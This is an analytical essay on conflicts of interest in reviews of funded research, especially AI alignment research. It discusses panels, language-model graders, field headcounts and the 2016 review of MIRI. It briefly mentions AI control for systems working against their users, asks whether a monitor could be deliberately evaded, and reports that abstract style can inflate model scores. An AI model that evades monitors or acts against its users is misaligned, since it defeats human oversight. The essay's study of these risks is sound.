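Müller offers no data, and conflict rules are only one cause of the shortage. Even before anyone excluded a reviewer for a conflict, the Italian register had no expert for 18 of the 205 fields and only one for another 25, although a project normally needs two reviewers. The ministry had built the register by inviting researchers to apply, and in some fields too few did. Müller also notes that reviewing pays little and does little for a career. A funder might gain more expertise by paying reviewers properly and searching harder than by relaxing its rules.

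The Dutch experiment on early-career awards suggests that insiders rely on surface signs too. Retrospective reviewers should depend on such signs less than proposal reviewers do, because they can also see how the research turned out.

Still, Müller is probably right about the direction of the effect. Distant reviewers in the medical school experiment gave generous scores, which fits his account. How much knowledge a panel loses will depend on the field, so a funder should measure it.

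Harrus proposes that reviewers without a conflict rate their own expertise on each proposal from 1 (their own area of research) to 5 (completely outside their field). The average for each proposal should ideally be below 2.5, and if it is above 3.5, the organizers should find additional reviewers. Some reviewers will overrate themselves, but the funder would at least know when its conflict rules had left a project without a competent judge.

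### Recusal, one project at a time

A panel loses less knowledge by recusing a member than by excluding them, because someone with a tie to one project can still judge the others. Harrus recommends that at least four people take part in the final discussion and grading of each proposal, and that the agency record the number. With fewer, one person's opinion carries too much weight.

This is a demanding standard in a small field. In the earlier example, each of the six members has a tie to 30 percent of the files. If the ties are independent, about 74 percent of the files would have four members free to grade them. The panel would need nine members to raise that to 97 percent. If each of the six had a tie to half of the files, 34 percent would meet the standard.

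Recusal also makes it harder to compare projects, because different people grade them. Suppose members 1 to 4 grade project A and members 3 to 6 grade project B. If the projects are equally good but members 1 and 2 grade everything one point higher than their colleagues do, project A's average will be half a point higher. The panel can correct for this by comparing each grade with the member's own average, if members have graded enough of the same projects. Harrus suggests a points system for combining members' rankings, partly because it can accommodate conflicts of interest.

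A program of 20 projects contains 190 possible pairs. If the six members of a panel each have ties to 30 percent of the projects on average, about 23 of those pairs would have fewer than two members who could judge both. Almost no member could judge all 20 projects. Such a panel can say which projects were sound, but it has a weak basis for ranking them or judging the program as a whole. Before the review starts, the funder can count the members able to judge each project and each pair, and recruit more people if there are too few.

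The rule also has to apply to the organizers. Harrus reports that NSF allowed program directors to choose the reviewers for a proposal on which they had a conflict, while NASA did not. She objects that a director who isn't allowed to read a proposal can't know what expertise it requires. In a retrospective review, the program's own staff have this conflict on every file, so someone else should choose the panel. Even then, the Swedish studies of medical grants suggest that when a member steps out because of a conflict, the remaining members may still favor that member's friends.

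### Supporters and critics on the same panel

If a funder can't find neutral reviewers, it can appoint known supporters and critics and let them argue. This makes their intellectual conflicts visible, though it doesn't remove them, and gives each side a reason to look for the other's mistakes. The panel loses little knowledge because both sides know the subject well. The National Academies do this to some extent when they balance opposing views on a committee.

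The Brussels rule that lets teams reject an expert protects a team from a personal enemy, but a team could also use it to remove the critic most likely to find a serious flaw. Rons and colleagues say that teams had to give reasons. A funder using this rule should accept evidence of personal hostility as a reason, but not a published scientific disagreement.

What the funder learns depends a great deal on how the panel reports. Suppose a supporter gives a program 8 out of 10, a critic gives it 4, and a third member gives it 6. An agreed grade of 6 would suggest that everyone thought the program was mediocre. Three separate grades show that the panel disagrees about something important, and a short statement from each side can explain the disagreement. Each side should also say what evidence would change its mind, so that the funder knows which study to pay for next.

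Publishing dissent may make reviewers more cautious, especially if they will soon need the other side's support for a job or grant. To encourage experts to speak more freely, the Brussels university kept the reports on individual teams confidential, attributed all the advice to the panel as a whole and attached no automatic consequences. Harrus recommends secret voting for a similar reason. A funder can still publish dissent by releasing the spread of secret grades and unsigned statements of the main disagreements. This works better with a larger panel, because on a panel of three, readers will guess who wrote what.

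There is little direct evidence that balanced panels judge research more accurately. A funder appointing a panel also cannot easily check that the members' opposing biases are about equally strong.

### Hiding the names

Hiding names is meant to stop reviewers from favoring friends and famous researchers. It does nothing about a reviewer's attachment to a theory.

Hiding authors' names works only if reviewers can't guess whose work they are reading. Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three computing conferences in 2016 to guess who wrote the papers. Depending on the conference, 74 to 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

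Those rates are encouraging for single papers in large fields, but less so for a program, where each reviewer has many chances to recognize someone. A reviewer who identifies 10 to 26 percent of projects will recognize about two to five in a program of 20. Even at the lower rate, the chance of recognizing none is only about 12 percent, assuming independent guesses. The rate for each project will probably be higher in a small field. Finished work is also easier to identify than a new submission because it is already online under the authors' names.

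A panel can't judge a program without knowing which program it is, so hiding names is mainly useful for grading individual projects. The funder could give reviewers short, anonymous descriptions of each project's methods and results, mixed with projects from other programs, and collect grades before revealing the names. If reviewers also recorded any guesses about whose work they were reading, the funder could check whether the projects they recognized received higher grades. But hiding names also prevents reviewers from using legitimate information about the team, such as whether its earlier results held up.

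### Splitting the questions

A program can be technically excellent but of no use to anyone, so a funder can ask specialists whether the research is correct and users whether it matters to them, as the National Academies recommended in 1999. Specialists who want their field to prosper then have less chance to exaggerate its usefulness, and users don't need to understand every method.

One group may not be able to judge both the quality of research and its value to society. Harrus points out that NSF recruits reviewers mainly for their scientific expertise but also asks them to judge a project's broader benefits to society. An expert on neutron stars, for example, has no special ability to decide which of two educational projects will do more good.

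The Norwegian law committee would have benefited from such a split. All seven members were legal researchers, and one of their most enthusiastic findings was that legal research had outstanding value to society. They relied heavily on examples that the institutions had chosen and described. Judges, civil servants and practicing lawyers could have told the committee which research they used and which they ignored.

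Funders can also divide the scientific questions between reviewers close to the program and outsiders. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, note that judging originality and importance to a field may require deep knowledge of that field, while a wider group can usually judge whether a study's methods are sound. A statistician with no tie to the program could check the analysis in most of its papers. That leaves fewer questions for the close reviewers, and outsiders can check some of their answers, for example by searching for earlier examples of an idea that a close reviewer called new.

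Users may also have ties to the program. A company that receives free tools from it will want it to continue, and people who have never heard of the research can't say whether it would help them. If specialists give a program 9 for correctness and users give it 3 for relevance, an average of 6 hides the main finding, so the report should keep the two grades separate. The case for splitting the panel rests on the mismatch between reviewers and questions, and direct comparisons of split and ordinary panels are hard to find.

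### A second reading of the draft

A funder can also have independent experts read the panel's draft before publication, as the National Academies do. In a small field, this is easier to arrange than a second panel, because the readers don't have to repeat the whole evaluation and many of them can come from outside the field. They can check the panel's reasoning and look for similar projects that it treated differently.

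Norway and Brussels sent drafts to the people under review, which is a different kind of check. An institution knows its own staff numbers and publications better than anyone, so it can correct errors quickly. But it has more reason to point out errors that make it look bad than errors that make it look good, so the draft will tend to become more favorable even if every correction is accurate. An independent reader should therefore see the corrections and look for remaining errors that favor the institution.

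A second reading doesn't remove any of the panel's ties, but it makes biased members justify their conclusions to people who don't share their interests. It adds some weeks to the review. A funder could measure its effect by keeping the first drafts and counting how often the readers changed a conclusion rather than just the wording. Without such counts, the evidence for a second reading is mostly that it is sensible and that the Academies have used it for many reviews.

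### Language models as graders

A language model has no coauthors or grants of its own to bias its judgment. Several researchers have tested whether models grade research as expert panels do, mostly using the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF).

The REF does not release its grades for individual articles, as *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains, so most large studies compare a model's score for an article with the average grade of the department that submitted it. Models also tend to give nearly every article a similar score, so according to *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), the useful information is how they rank the articles.

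The agreement is closest for whole departments. Kousha and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o-mini 1,872 statements in which departments described their research environment for REF 2021. The model scored each statement five times using the REF's guidelines, with instructions to be very strict because it had been too generous in earlier tests. The correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.6 in 27 of 34 fields, but weak or absent in classics and clinical medicine. In one field with 58 statements, the newer ChatGPT 5 reached 0.82, compared with 0.67 for 4o-mini. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.82 means the model and the panel would rank two randomly chosen departments in the same order about 80 percent of the time.

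Kousha and colleagues thought that even these correlations were unlikely to justify handing the whole task to a model. The model and the panels may have agreed partly because both gave higher scores to departments that described themselves well. Panels in the 2014 exercise said it was hard to separate the quality of a research environment from the quality of the writing about it, and the model had only the writing. The panels and the model could probably also recognize famous universities, which may be another reason their scores agreed.

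Langfeldt and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct test, with 58 articles that an information science department at Sheffield had rated internally. They had three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, score each article 30 times. The scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings. A model can't check an analysis for errors from the title and abstract alone. But the three models did about as well with those as with the full text, so the researchers called the scores guesses rather than evaluations.

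The models also rarely gave low grades. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a score of 3 out of 4 in 95 percent of 1,740 attempts when it read the articles as PDFs. In one case, the human reviewer thought a study's results might be useful locally but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini credited the study with "international excellence". Models like these would make retrospective panels even more generous.

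Researchers could also learn to write abstracts that a model scores highly. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,277 articles and found that, in many fields, longer and more complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high scores from ChatGPT than with high grades from experts. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, sentence length had a correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with grades Thelwall had given the same articles. The study did not test whether rewriting an abstract would raise its score, so a funder should test this before relying on a model.

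Repeated runs of a model are likely to share the same biases, so they are not equivalent to additional reviewers. Langfeldt and colleagues found that a model's reports on the same article were almost identical in content, and that OpenAI's two models tended to agree more with each other than with the human ratings.

When a model reviews AI research, the company that made it may have a stake in the result. The company may employ, fund or compete with the researchers under review, and it controls how the model is trained. The model could favor the company's approach even if nobody intended this, for instance because its training data included many of the company's papers. A funder can check for this by having models from several companies grade the same projects with names removed. If each model grades its own maker's projects higher than the other models do, that is evidence of bias. Even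 if the models agree, they may all be biased toward the kind of research that AI companies do.

All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and the result for ChatGPT 5 suggests that newer ones may agree better with panels. For now, the safest use of the models is to show human reviewers which grades to recheck, because a model's mistake then takes up only a few minutes of the panel's time. The panel grades the projects first, then looks again at the few on which it and the models disagree most, and explains its decision.

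### The remedies compared

The evidence ratings in the table cover how well each remedy improves a panel's verdict on finished research, a harder test than whether the remedy is practical.

| Remedy | Tie removed or reduced | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers from abroad | Shared employer and national budget | Less local knowledge, and sometimes a language barrier | Weak: wide use, but no comparison with domestic panels |
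| Outsiders vote, insiders testify | Dependence on the program among voters | Voters rely on what the witnesses tell them | Weak: mostly reasoning from related studies |
| Recusal item by item | Direct ties to single projects | Fewer judges per project and poorer comparisons | Moderate for the risk of favoritism, weak for how well recusal prevents it |
| Supporters and critics, with published dissent | None, but opposing intellectual conflicts may offset each other | Conflict on the panel, and caution if members are identifiable | Weak: it depends on biases of similar size |
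| Hidden names | Friendship and reputation | No information about the team's record | Moderate for single papers, weak for whole programs |
| Split questions | Specialists' influence over the verdict on relevance | More people to recruit, and separate verdicts to reconcile | Weak: a sound rationale, but little direct testing |
| Independent review of the draft | None, but biased conclusions face outside scrutiny | Several weeks, and no new evidence | Weak: long use, but no measured effect |
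| Language models as graders | Friendship and dependence on the funder, but perhaps not the maker's interests | Shallow reading, few low grades and possible manipulation | Moderate for agreement with panels on rankings, weak for accuracy |

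## How many people could review alignment research without a conflict?

The remedy a funder needs depends on how many qualified reviewers remain after it applies its conflict rules. By a rough count, alignment research has almost no such reviewers for its smallest research agendas, but more than a panel could use for many technical questions.

### A field of about 600 people

The latest headcount is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. It lists 68 active technical AI safety organizations with an estimated 620 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The author found the organizations through Google searches and an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. At the growth rate the author fitted to the data, 21 percent a year, the total would now be about 750.

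Sorted by type of employer, the 620 divide roughly as follows.

| Employer | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits, training programs and smaller companies | 350 |
| University groups | 130 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 |
| UK government bodies | 50 |

The count has errors in both directions. It includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. It also covers security and the testing of models for dangerous abilities, so not all of the 620 work on alignment in the narrow sense. But the count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes. An academic objected in the comments that the author had counted only the staff of organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. Many university researchers work on the same problems without using the label, and the commenter thought Chinese institutes were missing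 too. These people are the most likely to have no ties, so leaving them out makes the field look more closely connected than it is.

Each agenda has far fewer specialists. The post lists each organization under a single research area. Interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network, has 122 people at ten organizations. AI control, the search for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, has 11 people at two organizations. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, has eight people at three. The labels are crude, since all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do.

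### Shared funders, employers and teachers

The headcount doesn't record funding, so it can't show how many of these people depend on the same funder. But the main philanthropic funders are few and closely connected. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports work on many of the field's agendas, mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a small group of donors, the largest of whom is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often to individuals, until it closed this year. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

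Some people have worked for more than one of these funders. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund run by EA Funds were also on the staff of Open Philanthropy. According to EA Funds, both planned to step down as chairs because EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted more separation.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers will direct about $2.8 million of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that one of them started. Another $0.9 million will go to the replacement fund, which the announcement's author plans to advise. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both contributing to the platform's first round, which is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter replied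 that the choice of recipients posed a more important conflict, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if people recognized it.

Many of the 90 people at the large AI companies presumably own shares in their employer, and those shares could lose value if a panel found that the company's safety methods did not work. They may keep the shares when they leave, so changing jobs doesn't necessarily end the conflict. Employees' wealth may also soon pay for much more research. The managers closing the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that other funders wanted to know how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees, and EA Funds is betting that a lot of new philanthropic money will arrive soon. More donors would make researchers less dependent on any one of them, but some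 of these donors would own part of the companies whose models the research examines.

Training programs add ties that conflict forms can miss. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with established researchers, who may later write their references or hire them. NSF's list covers doctoral advisers and recent co-authors but not fellowship mentors. A reviewer who never published with their fellowship mentor could honestly complete the form without naming that mentor.

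### What the funders' own rules allow

The Long-Term Future Fund wrote unusually specific rules in a draft policy, *Request for Feedback* (2020). It expected to make many grants to people its managers already knew, so it relied mostly on disclosure. Managers had to recuse themselves from decisions about close relatives, romantic partners and anyone who had been a romantic partner in the past year. A manager who shared a house with an applicant, or had spent more than about 50 hours working with one on a project, had to disclose this but could still vote. Managers didn't have to disclose ordinary friendships or recuse themselves because of them. The draft supplemented a general policy on employment and financial ties.

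Some readers thought this was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves over any close friendship or active collaboration. Another argued that recusal had little downside, because the manager could still give colleagues information and they would have to investigate more thoroughly.

The drafter replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The managers worked part-time and could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant as a full committee. If the one knowledgeable person withdrew, the others would have to reject the project or take that person's word for it. If they took that person's word, their votes would look like independent judgments but would reflect how much they trusted their colleague.

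This is a good argument against recusal when a committee has only an hour, but a retrospective review can take longer. A funder could pay a capable researcher from a neighboring field to spend two weeks on a project. That would make little sense for a $20,000 application but may be reasonable for a program that has spent several million dollars.

EA Funds later adopted a stricter default, under which managers with a close friendship or close working relationship with an applicant stay out of both the discussion and the vote. But if this left nobody who could evaluate the application well, and no other good funder could take it over, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to no evaluation. Its example was an AI safety project whose applicant lived with the only available person who understood the research. This exception resembles the National Academies' test for unavoidable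 conflicts, but EA Funds did not require managers to disclose the conflict publicly.

Recusals do less harm in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process. Six recommenders assess the applications in each round, and the donors have the final say, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. In 2024 the fund calculated grants from donors' and recommenders' estimates of how much good additional money would do at each organization, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In an earlier round, which gave away $9.6 million, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it. The applicant could still do well, because it needed one enthusiastic recommender rather than a majority. A retrospective panel can't work this way, because it has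 to find out what went wrong as well as whether anyone liked the project.

Under Open Philanthropy's policy in force in August 2025, staff who investigated grants had to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees whose interests might overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. NSF's list leaves out mentors. For each serious conflict, the legal team decided whether to tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator. The team considered whether reasonable alternative reviewers were available, so the same friendship could lead to recusal in a large field but only disclosure in a small one.

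The lists are internal. Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such relationships in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also argues there that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. That may be right, but donors and outside researchers can't easily check whether grants with a connection turned out better or worse than the others. Coefficient Giving could let the organizers of a retrospective review make this comparison by giving them the relevant lists in confidence.

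### One paper, 406 pairs

Alignment researchers sometimes write long papers together to set out the state of an agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) does this for the branch of interpretability in which researchers try to work out the computations a network performs. It has 29 authors from 19 institutions.

A paper with n authors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of co-authors, so this paper's 29 authors form 406 pairs. Under NSF's 48-month window, neither member of a pair can review the other's project until January 2029. Some pairs had probably worked together before, so not all 406 conflicts are new, but the paper alone would be enough to create them.

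| Reason for exclusion | Pairs of authors |
|---|---|
| Co-authors in the past 48 months | 406 |
| Same employer, as given on the paper | 23 |
| Same funder, counting Schmidt Sciences for Apollo's authors only | 15 |
| Same funder, counting Schmidt Sciences for everyone | 406 |

The employer figure comes from five groups of authors: six at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior; three each at Anthropic and MIT; and two each at Google DeepMind and Northeastern University. A funder screening the authors today would have to check who has changed employers.

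NSF has no general bar on people who share a funder, but the last two rows show the effect one could have. Apollo compiled the paper on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, which connects Apollo's six authors to Schmidt Sciences. The other 23 authors should count if they received any of its money, and a funder would have to ask them. Either way, the employer and funder bars exclude only pairs that the co-author bar already excludes.

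Joint authorship of such a paper may be a weak tie. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as Apollo's synthesis of the authors' perspectives, which does not necessarily reflect any one author's views. Two people could each have sent comments to Apollo without speaking to each other. If only the pairs that include an Apollo author really collaborated, there would be 153 tied pairs instead of 406. A funder could reasonably treat a 29-author review differently from a three-author experiment, provided it adopted the rule before seeing whom it would exclude.

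### Is everyone who is qualified tied?

Conflict rules usually leave most of the field eligible to review a single project. If the program made a grant to one of Apollo's authors, for example, the co-author and employer rules would exclude about 42 people: 19 at Apollo and 23 co-authors elsewhere. More than 90 percent of the field would still be eligible, though many of them would know little about the project.

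Reviewers for a whole program are harder to find. If the program had a grantee at each of the 19 institutions, the employer rule would exclude about 230 of the 620 people in the headcount. It would exclude 96 of the 122 at interpretability organizations. The other 26 work at Transluce, Tilde, Guide Labs and Simplex. Transluce employs 15 of them, so if a conflict ruled out Transluce too, 11 would be left. Some of those would be too busy or too junior, and others might have written papers with a grantee.

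The number of people without a conflict also depends on how the ties are distributed. About 19 percent of all possible pairs among the 122 people share an employer, and these ties are clustered within organizations. If all 20 grantees worked at Anthropic and Goodfire, the two largest interpretability organizations on the list, 53 people would share no employer with any of them. If the same number of ties were distributed at random, only about two of the 122 would have no tie to any of 20 grantees.

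In agent foundations, the premise is nearly true. Five of the eight people on the list are at one organization, and a program that funded all three organizations would give all eight a conflict. The only specialists left to review it would be unaffiliated researchers and people who have left the field.

A funder could improve on these estimates with little effort by listing everyone who has published on the program's subject in the past five years, including academics who don't call their work AI safety. It could then apply its rules one at a time and publish how many people remain after each. The counts would show which rule causes the shortage, and would make it difficult to justify appointing a friend by claiming that nobody else was qualified.

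### Which questions need a specialist?

These counts assume that only people who work on the same agenda are qualified to review it. That assumption is too narrow for many of the questions a panel asks. Sharkey and colleagues discuss several problems that other fields have studied for longer.

| Question about a finished project | Who could judge it |
|---|---|
| Does the network use the concept that the researchers found in it, or does its activity merely correlate with the concept? | Statistician |
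| Is there a sound mathematical basis for the way the researchers divided the network into parts? | Learning theorist |
| Are those parts real units of computation? | Neuroscientist |
| Could someone deliberately evade a monitor built on the method? | Security researcher |
| Do people who use the tool make better decisions about the model? | Researcher in human-computer interaction |
| Would the result still help with much more capable systems? | Alignment specialist |
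| Was this a good problem to choose, given the others? | Specialists from several agendas |

The field's definition of success also helps outsiders review its work. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve another practical goal. A statistician could hold back some inputs, ask the grantees to predict what the network will do with them, and compare the predictions with those of a simple rule that ignores the mechanisms. The statistician would need help choosing fair inputs but wouldn't need to have built a career in alignment.

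The last two questions are harder to assign to reviewers outside the field. They depend on what future AI systems will be like and how they might fail, so there is no result to check yet. Specialists also have the most at stake in these questions.

### What outsiders miss and insiders assume

The argument for specialist reviewers is that outsiders tend to apply the standards of their own field. One well-known interpretability project studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do this by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterward. A security researcher could reasonably ask why anyone had spent so long studying simple addition, while someone in the field would see a rare case in which researchers had worked out a complete and unexpected method by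 examining a network's internals.

For a similar reason, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose part-time evaluators who did the same kind of work as their grantees. According to the closing announcement, full-time grantmakers without long experience in an area rarely understand it well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook. A retrospective panel needs such knowledge less, except when judging whether work that has not yet produced anything useful might still do so.

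The case against relying on specialists is that they may share an assumption that none of them has a reason to question. In interpretability, for example, some early researchers studied networks one neuron at a time, hoping that each neuron had its own meaning, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had reported the same of neurons in the brain by 2007, and Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1981 that a network's representations need not correspond to single neurons. A neuroscientist on a review panel in 2012 would have had good grounds to ask whether each neuron had its own meaning.

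Insiders do sometimes test their own assumptions. Interpretability researchers themselves documented the problem with single neurons, and the 2025 paper states that the methods of dividing up a network that replaced them lack solid theoretical foundations and that the field is still far from most of its goals. But the paper is about how interpretability could work better. A funder also needs to know whether the money would do more good in another agenda, and 29 people who work on interpretability are poorly placed to judge that.

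Specialists from other agendas are a useful compromise. Even if the program had a grantee at each of the 19 institutions, about 360 people in the headcount would work neither at those institutions nor at an interpretability organization. A researcher in AI control knows what an alignment method is supposed to achieve and has less at stake in whether interpretability is the way to achieve it. Such a reviewer may still compete with the grantees for Coefficient Giving's money, so the panel should ask about funding as well as co-authors. If the funder doubts an assumption that all the agendas share, such as that we can learn much about later models from experiments on today's, at least some of the reviewers have to come from outside AI safety.

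## What happened when outsiders reviewed alignment research?

Outside reviews of alignment research are rare. The most thorough public one dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had 12 people assess recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on agent foundations. The reviewers read completed research, but Open Philanthropy wanted their verdict to decide on a new grant. Later reviews covered a set of small grants and a training program, and did not assess the research in the same technical depth.

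### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant MIRI's agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. It divided the questions between two groups. Eight external reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) judged mainly whether each result was new, hard to obtain and well argued. Four technical advisers judged whether the work advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of it would make AI safer.

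Open Philanthropy named the advisers but not the external reviewers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later helped found Anthropic. Two advisers and one or two external reviewers read each of four papers. A fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda as a whole. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

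MIRI chose the five results from its work of the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on.

That precaution did not remove Christiano's tie to MIRI. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), a reply to the reviews, cites a 2015 paper that Christiano wrote with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Each of the three finished papers under review had Fallenstein or Taylor as an author, so NSF's 48-month rule would have barred Christiano from reviewing any of them. He was the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might come from deeper understanding,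 but it could equally have come from sympathy with his co-authors, and the review had no way to tell which.

The advisers also had an intellectual conflict of interest. They and Open Philanthropy's staff shared an intuition that safety research is most promising when it stays close to the latest machine learning, whereas MIRI's agenda was mostly mathematical. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, but none of the four advisers was a committed supporter of MIRI's approach, and it was not the external reviewers' job to judge whether that approach would make AI safer.

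### Three papers and nine reviews

The three finished papers are about reasoning with limited means. The first, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that checks proofs about its own future versions. Gödel's theorems prevent a consistent logical system of this kind from proving its own consistency, but it can prove the consistency of a slightly weaker system. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that produces a tower of such systems, where each extra level requires one more assumption about very large infinite sets.

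The other two papers deal with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi at position 10^100, but a reasonable probability that it is a 7 is one in ten. The coherence paper describes an algorithm that improves its probabilities while respecting the logical relationships between statements.

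The delays paper is about learning from answers that arrive later and later. If the answer to question n takes eⁿ steps to arrive, a learner has seen only 13 answers after a million steps, too few to tell which source of predictions to trust. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that one of the sources makes the best possible predictions.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains all five external reviews of these papers and four of the six reviews by advisers. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, estimated beforehand each paper's chance of a "good" external verdict, and the table shows his estimates next to the reviews.

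| Paper | Soares's forecast | External reviewers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | 10% | One reviewer, who called it an important milestone | Two: one found it about as promising as other safety research, the other less promising than usual |
| Coherence | 20% | Two, neither much impressed, though one was enthusiastic about the general area | One, who rated it average to below average in promise |
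| Delays | 8% | Two, who both saw little value in it and questioned the proofs | One, who rated it average to below average in promise |

The reviews of the proof-checking paper show why it helps to judge technical quality and relevance separately. The external reviewer knew the subject well and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality, but they doubted that future AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems. Judging by these reviews, the paper was strong but addressed a problem that may never arise. Averaging the three opinions would have made it look mediocre.

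The two external reviewers of the delays paper disagreed about basic facts. One listed nine related works and pointed out that an existing theorem covered delays of unlimited length. The other believed that nobody had studied such delays before. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. Open Philanthropy had chosen both for their relevant expertise, so reviewers may not be able to answer its question about difficulty reliably.

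The reviewer who knew the earlier work also found specific, apparently repairable errors in the proofs. The adviser who read the same paper had called its technical quality reasonable. MIRI issued errata that year.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research the funder might support. Discussion among Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested that the five results together were about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This is harsh for an organization that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the five results were only a sample of MIRI's output, and the sample favored newer staff.

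### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the verdicts and say which results would be informative. This took almost no effort and made it harder for either side to reinterpret the reviews afterward.

Soares was right that most external reviewers would be unimpressed. He was too pessimistic about the proof-checking paper and too optimistic about errors, since he had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He also thought the choice of papers was unfavorable. Open Philanthropy did not include another result on his list, a solution to a problem in game theory, which he gave a more than 40 percent chance of impressing outsiders.

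MIRI claimed more broadly that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, had given a reason in an email before the review. He expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores, which would look obvious to anyone who had not spent years on the problem. If he was right, reviewers who judge a result by how hard it was to derive will favor the wrong work.

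That argument is plausible, but it makes outside reviews less useful to a funder. Suppose outsiders would be unimpressed 90 percent of the time if MIRI had made little progress, and 80 percent of the time if it had made a lot. A funder that started out thinking the two equally likely would put the chance of real progress at 47 percent after an unimpressed review and 67 percent after an enthusiastic one. With these invented figures, the funder would learn little from an unimpressed review. A funder that accepts the argument therefore needs another test that a program could fail, such as whether people outside it are using its ideas by a set date.

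In his reply to the reviews, Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He said neither the coherence paper nor the delays paper was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the clash between the simplest method for respecting logic and the simplest method for learning from patterns. Attempts to reconcile them had led to "logical induction", a more general method that does both. One reviewer had objected that the coherence algorithm was impossibly slow. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that the existing ideals of reasoning it hoped to improve on could not be computed at all.

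He thought the main remaining disagreements were about the future. One was how hard it would be to align very capable AI systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviews of individual papers could not settle either question, though both mattered more to the grant than any proof did.

### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

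Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended giving MIRI any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. It gave $500,000, the amount it felt best signaled its attitude. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date.

Most of the reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with explaining the problem of aligning AI early and in detail, and expected it to bring more researchers into the field. It wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. It also doubted its own verdict, because so few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Someone who saw only the grant would have thought the reviews were much better than they were.

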